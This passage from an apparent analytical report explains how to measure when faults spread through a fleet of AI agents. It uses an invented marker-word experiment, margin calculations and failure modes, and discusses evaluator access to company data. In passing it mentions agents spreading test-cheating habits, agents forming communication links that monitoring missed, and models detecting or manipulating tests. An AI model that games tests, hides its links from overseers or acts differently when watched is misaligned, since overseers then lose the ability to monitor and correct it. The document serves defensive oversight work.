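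3. Find the control variable. The mechanism should determine what to measure, which may not be the number that the company already plots.
4. Measure the control variable at several scales below the suspected threshold. A single measurement gives a level but no trend.
5. Extrapolate with an interval, and base decisions on the pessimistic end of it.
6. Set a margin that leaves enough time to act.
7. Repeat the measurement after each change to the model or its deployment.

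A fixed calendar may not be enough for the last step. Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and its policy requires extra analysis when the company has a model that is significantly more capable or poses significantly greater risks. Adding links between copies of an old model wouldn't clearly require that analysis. Changes in instructions matter too, since a single sentence sharply raised cheating in Vaid's experiments.

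The data depend on the mechanism:

| Mechanism | Control variable | Data needed | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many steps must all work | Accuracy per step | Step-by-step records of tasks of several lengths | Developers, and outside testers who can run the model |
| A rival falls behind | Remaining gap in cost or quality | Success rates on real work, and each buyer's costs of switching | Mostly the buyers |
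| Faults spread along links | R = qκ | Who reads whose work, and how often exposed agents do and don't adopt a fault | Companies that run the agents |
| Adoption depends on earlier adoption | Spread of adoption thresholds | How each firm or agent responds to one, two or more adopters | For agents, anyone who can run them; for firms, usually nobody |
| Copies cooperate | Number of agents sharing a goal | Success rates at several team sizes, and how fast defenders shut agents down | Developers, cloud companies and targets each hold a part |
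| AI speeds up AI research | Returns to research and AI's share of the work | Monthly records of progress, staff, computing power and AI use | AI developers |
| People lose skills | Share of work that people delegate | Regular tests of people working without AI | Employers, schools and professional bodies |

Population pacing, for example, means adding agents gradually and staying below the estimated critical size. One of the main inputs to that estimate is how quickly companies shut intruders down, and evaluators can only guess at this without other companies' records.

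### An invented example

Suppose a company runs 10,000 coding agents that read each other's files. It fears that one agent's bad habit could spread through much of the fleet, and suspects that a single contact is enough to pass it on. If so, the control variable is R = qκ, where q is the crossing probability and κ is the mean excess degree.

To measure q, evaluators plant markers, which are odd but harmless habits such as ending code comments with the word "heron". The spread of a marker is better evidence of copying than the spread of a real fault. Agents with the same difficult task may all start cheating without copying anyone, but an agent is very unlikely to start writing "heron" on its own. The evaluators choose 50 agents at random and give each a different word, so they can trace every marker back to the agent that started with it.

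They then follow 20 links from each of the 50 agents for two weeks, 1,000 links in total. The agent at the other end picks up the habit in 20 cases, so q is 2%, with a 95% interval of about 1.3% to 3.1%. Each of the 50 agents has 21 links in its access records, so κ is 20. R is therefore 0.4, with an interval of 0.26 to 0.61. For now, a bad habit that starts with one agent would reach fewer than two agents on average, including the first.

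However, the company keeps giving its agents access to more shared files, and κ doubles every three months. If q stays the same, R grows as follows:

| Months from now | κ | Lower estimate of R | Central estimate | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 25 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 32 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.65 | 1.01 | 1.55 |
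| 6 | 80 | 1.04 | 1.60 | 2.46 |

The upper estimate reaches 1 after about two months, the central estimate after about four and the lower estimate after just under six. A larger test would narrow this range. To estimate q to within about 10%, the evaluators would need to follow around 19,000 links.

They can also check the result without using κ, by counting how many agents pick up the habit from the 20 newly affected ones. Each of the 20 has about 20 further links, so at a crossing probability of 2%, they should pass the habit to about eight more agents. Eight new cases from 20 would give R = 0.4. A count well above eight would mean that something is wrong with the assumptions.

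### How large should the margin be?

The margin has to cover the time until the next test and the time needed to act on its result. Let t be the time until the next test, *a* the time it takes to cut enough links, and d the doubling time of κ. The company is safe until it can next respond if

(upper estimate of R) × 2^((t + *a*)/d) < 1

With monthly tests and a month to cut links, the upper estimate has to be below 0.63. Today's estimate of 0.61 is just under that limit, but next month's 0.77 would be over it, and the company would have to start cutting links. If the company tested only every three months, the limit would fall to 0.40 and it would have to start cutting links now. Frequent testing lets a company run its agents closer to the threshold without taking more risk.

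A company might also set its limit for R below one, because cascades are already large just below that threshold. If it could tolerate cascades averaging no more than five agents, it would need to keep R at or below 0.8.

AI companies already apply margins to capability, though less quantitatively. OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold if the company can't rule that out, even without direct evidence that the model has crossed it. It also treats a single test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools or prompts may bring out more. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safeguards before models reach its critical capability levels.

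OpenAI used its margin in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached OpenAI's highest level for cyberattacks. Twenty-five days later, *Path to Astra* concluded that the model had reached that level. If OpenAI had waited for this conclusion, it would have started its extra precautions more than three weeks later.

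### How the estimate could go wrong

The interval of 0.26 to 0.61 covers only the luck of which links the markers crossed. Larger errors could come from the assumptions.

#### The wrong mechanism

Suppose agents adopt a habit only after seeing it in the work of two others. Because every marker in the example has a single source, no marker would spread, and the evaluators would estimate R at zero. Yet in a random network of 10,000 agents with 21 links each, planting the same word in about 14 random agents at once would typically spread it to nearly the whole network. Evaluators can check whether agents need more than one source by giving some agents in a small, separate group one source of a marker and others two or three.

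#### Links that nobody recorded

If the true κ were 50 rather than 20, R would already be one. The access records wouldn't show links that the agents had made themselves, as OpenAI's agents did when they set up a message board during the Hugging Face incident. Companies may not be watching all the places where such links could form. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools.

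Markers can help here if evaluators search the whole fleet for them instead of only the agents on the other end of known links. A "heron" in the work of an agent with no recorded path to the source would be strong evidence of a hidden link. Finding none would be weaker evidence that there are no hidden links, because with q at 2%, a marker would miss most of those too.

#### Agents that respond differently

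Agents may copy a harmless marker word less readily than a shortcut that helps them pass a test, or more readily than an instruction to do something dangerous. A better marker would appeal to agents for the same reason as the habit evaluators fear, for example because it appears to save time.

Agents might also recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic's policy warns that AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists undetected awareness of testing among the limitations of its safety case. If agents ignore markers because they suspect a test, the estimate of q will be too low.

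The length of the test also matters. If an agent has a 2% chance of picking up a habit in each two-week period, and a real fault would last eight weeks, then q is 7.8% and R is about 1.6, which the two-week test would have missed.

#### Hubs that the sample missed

Suppose ten of the 10,000 agents are hubs with 2,000 links each, perhaps because they coordinate the others. These ten raise κ from 20 to about 190, and R from 0.4 to 3.8. A random sample of 50 agents has a 95% chance of containing none of them.

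About 9% of link ends belong to hubs, so the evaluators could find the hubs by choosing 50 random links and examining the agent at the end of each. The chance of missing every hub would fall to about 1%. Following the markers for a second step would also expose the problem, because the 20 newly affected agents would pass the habit to around 77 others instead of eight.

#### Links that succeed or fail together

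All 1,000 links in the test start from 50 agents. If an agent writes so clearly that many readers copy it, or so obscurely that none do, its 20 links don't count as 20 independent trials. The test might then provide only as much information as about 200 independent links. With four crossings in 200, q would still be 2%, but its interval would widen to 0.8–5.0%, and today's upper estimate of R would be 1.0. The evaluators could avoid much of this problem by planting markers in more agents and following fewer links from each.

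#### Extrapolating too far

The forecast assumes that q stays at 2% as κ grows. But an agent with more files to read might read each one less carefully. Suppose the evaluators had also tested groups of agents where κ was 5, and found 40 crossings in 1,000 links instead of 20. Then q would have halved while κ quadrupled, which suggests that q falls with the square root of κ. R would grow more slowly, and its central estimate would reach one in about eight months instead of four.

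Even that correction is uncertain because it depends on only 60 crossings. Allowing for chance in the comparison, the central date could be anywhere from about four and a half months to three years away. Testing at more scales would help, but the forecast could still fail if agents behaved differently beyond the range of the tests. One sign of this would be a latest measurement that didn't fit the curve from the earlier ones.

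The forecast also assumes a growth rate for κ. If the company connected all its agents to a single shared notebook, κ could rise more in an afternoon than it did in the previous year. The forecast date holds only if nobody makes such a change, so an evaluator should ask about planned changes as well as past growth.

### False alarms and missed thresholds

Precautions can delay training and raise computing costs. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing being monitored. Automated detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything worrying to more powerful AI investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within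 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Whether such a cost is worth paying depends on how likely the harm is and how much of it the precaution would prevent. Suppose a company spends $1 million a month running its agents, so monitoring costs $200,000. Under OpenAI's framework, losses above $1 billion from one incident are severe. If monitoring would always prevent a $1 billion loss, it would pay for itself once the chance of that loss exceeded one in 5,000 each month. If it worked only one time in ten, the chance would have to exceed one in 500. But for a fault that would cost $1 million to clean up, even perfect monitoring would be worthwhile only if the monthly chance were above 20%.

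The balance also depends on what happens after the threshold is crossed. If spread then sustains itself, halting the control variable no longer stops the harm. Missing the threshold does more damage in that case, so a wider margin makes sense.

False alarms can also lead people to ignore real ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 agent networks, only 17% of the 230 alarms were correct. If the operators retested the flagged networks with a second signal that was equally accurate and made independent errors, 70 alarms would remain, and 46% of them would be correct. But 18 of the 50 networks in danger would now go unflagged, up from ten. A reasonable compromise is to take easy precautions after one alarm, such as freezing the number of links, and to save more demanding ones for networks that fail both tests.

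Knowing the mechanism can also make precautions less disruptive. In the example with ten hubs, isolating those ten agents would bring R from 3.8 back to about 0.4 while the other 9,990 kept working. A company that knew only that faults were spreading might have to stop the whole fleet.

Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. This is a reasonable objection to long pauses that nobody else joins, but a much weaker one to measuring q and κ or cutting unnecessary links, because these steps slow a company down very little.

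### Who can see the deployment data?

To run the marker test, an outside evaluator would need permission to change agents' files and read their logs. Some evaluators gained much deeper access to AI companies in 2026, but mainly to the companies' internal work.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". The company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have company equipment, workspace in its offices and access to internal tools. This is a large change from METR's earlier review of the company's misalignment risks, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied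 only on the company's internal report.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators may publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, though it removed nothing. In its later assessment of Anthropic's research, METR couldn't publish the redacted evidence, but it had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers could therefore see how much they had to take on trust but couldn't check the reasoning. This would be a serious limitation for a threshold estimate, since a small error in κ or q can put the estimated R on the wrong side of one.

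Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no agreed standards for what evaluators inside a company should be able to see. Access to a developer's internal tools might not include records of what its customers' agents do. Many of those records belong to the customers, because the agents work in the customers' systems. A developer may see each request to its model without knowing which other agents will read the answer.

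Anthropic may soon have better data. Under its policy, once the company meets the research threshold, it will keep central logs of all critical AI-development activity and use AI to search them for problems. Evaluators with access to those logs might be able to measure the links between the company's own agents.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes the closest precedent for customers' data, a pilot in which three outside groups designed studies of real use, Anthropic collected the data, and the groups independently analysed the aggregate results. But aggregates often hide what matters for a threshold, just as the average number of links hides κ.

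But calculating κ requires only one more aggregate, the average of the squared number of links, and calculating q requires only the number of agents exposed to a fault and the number that adopted it. A company that runs agents could calculate all of these without showing anyone the conversations. Outsiders would still have to trust that its records included every link, unless they could also plant their own markers.
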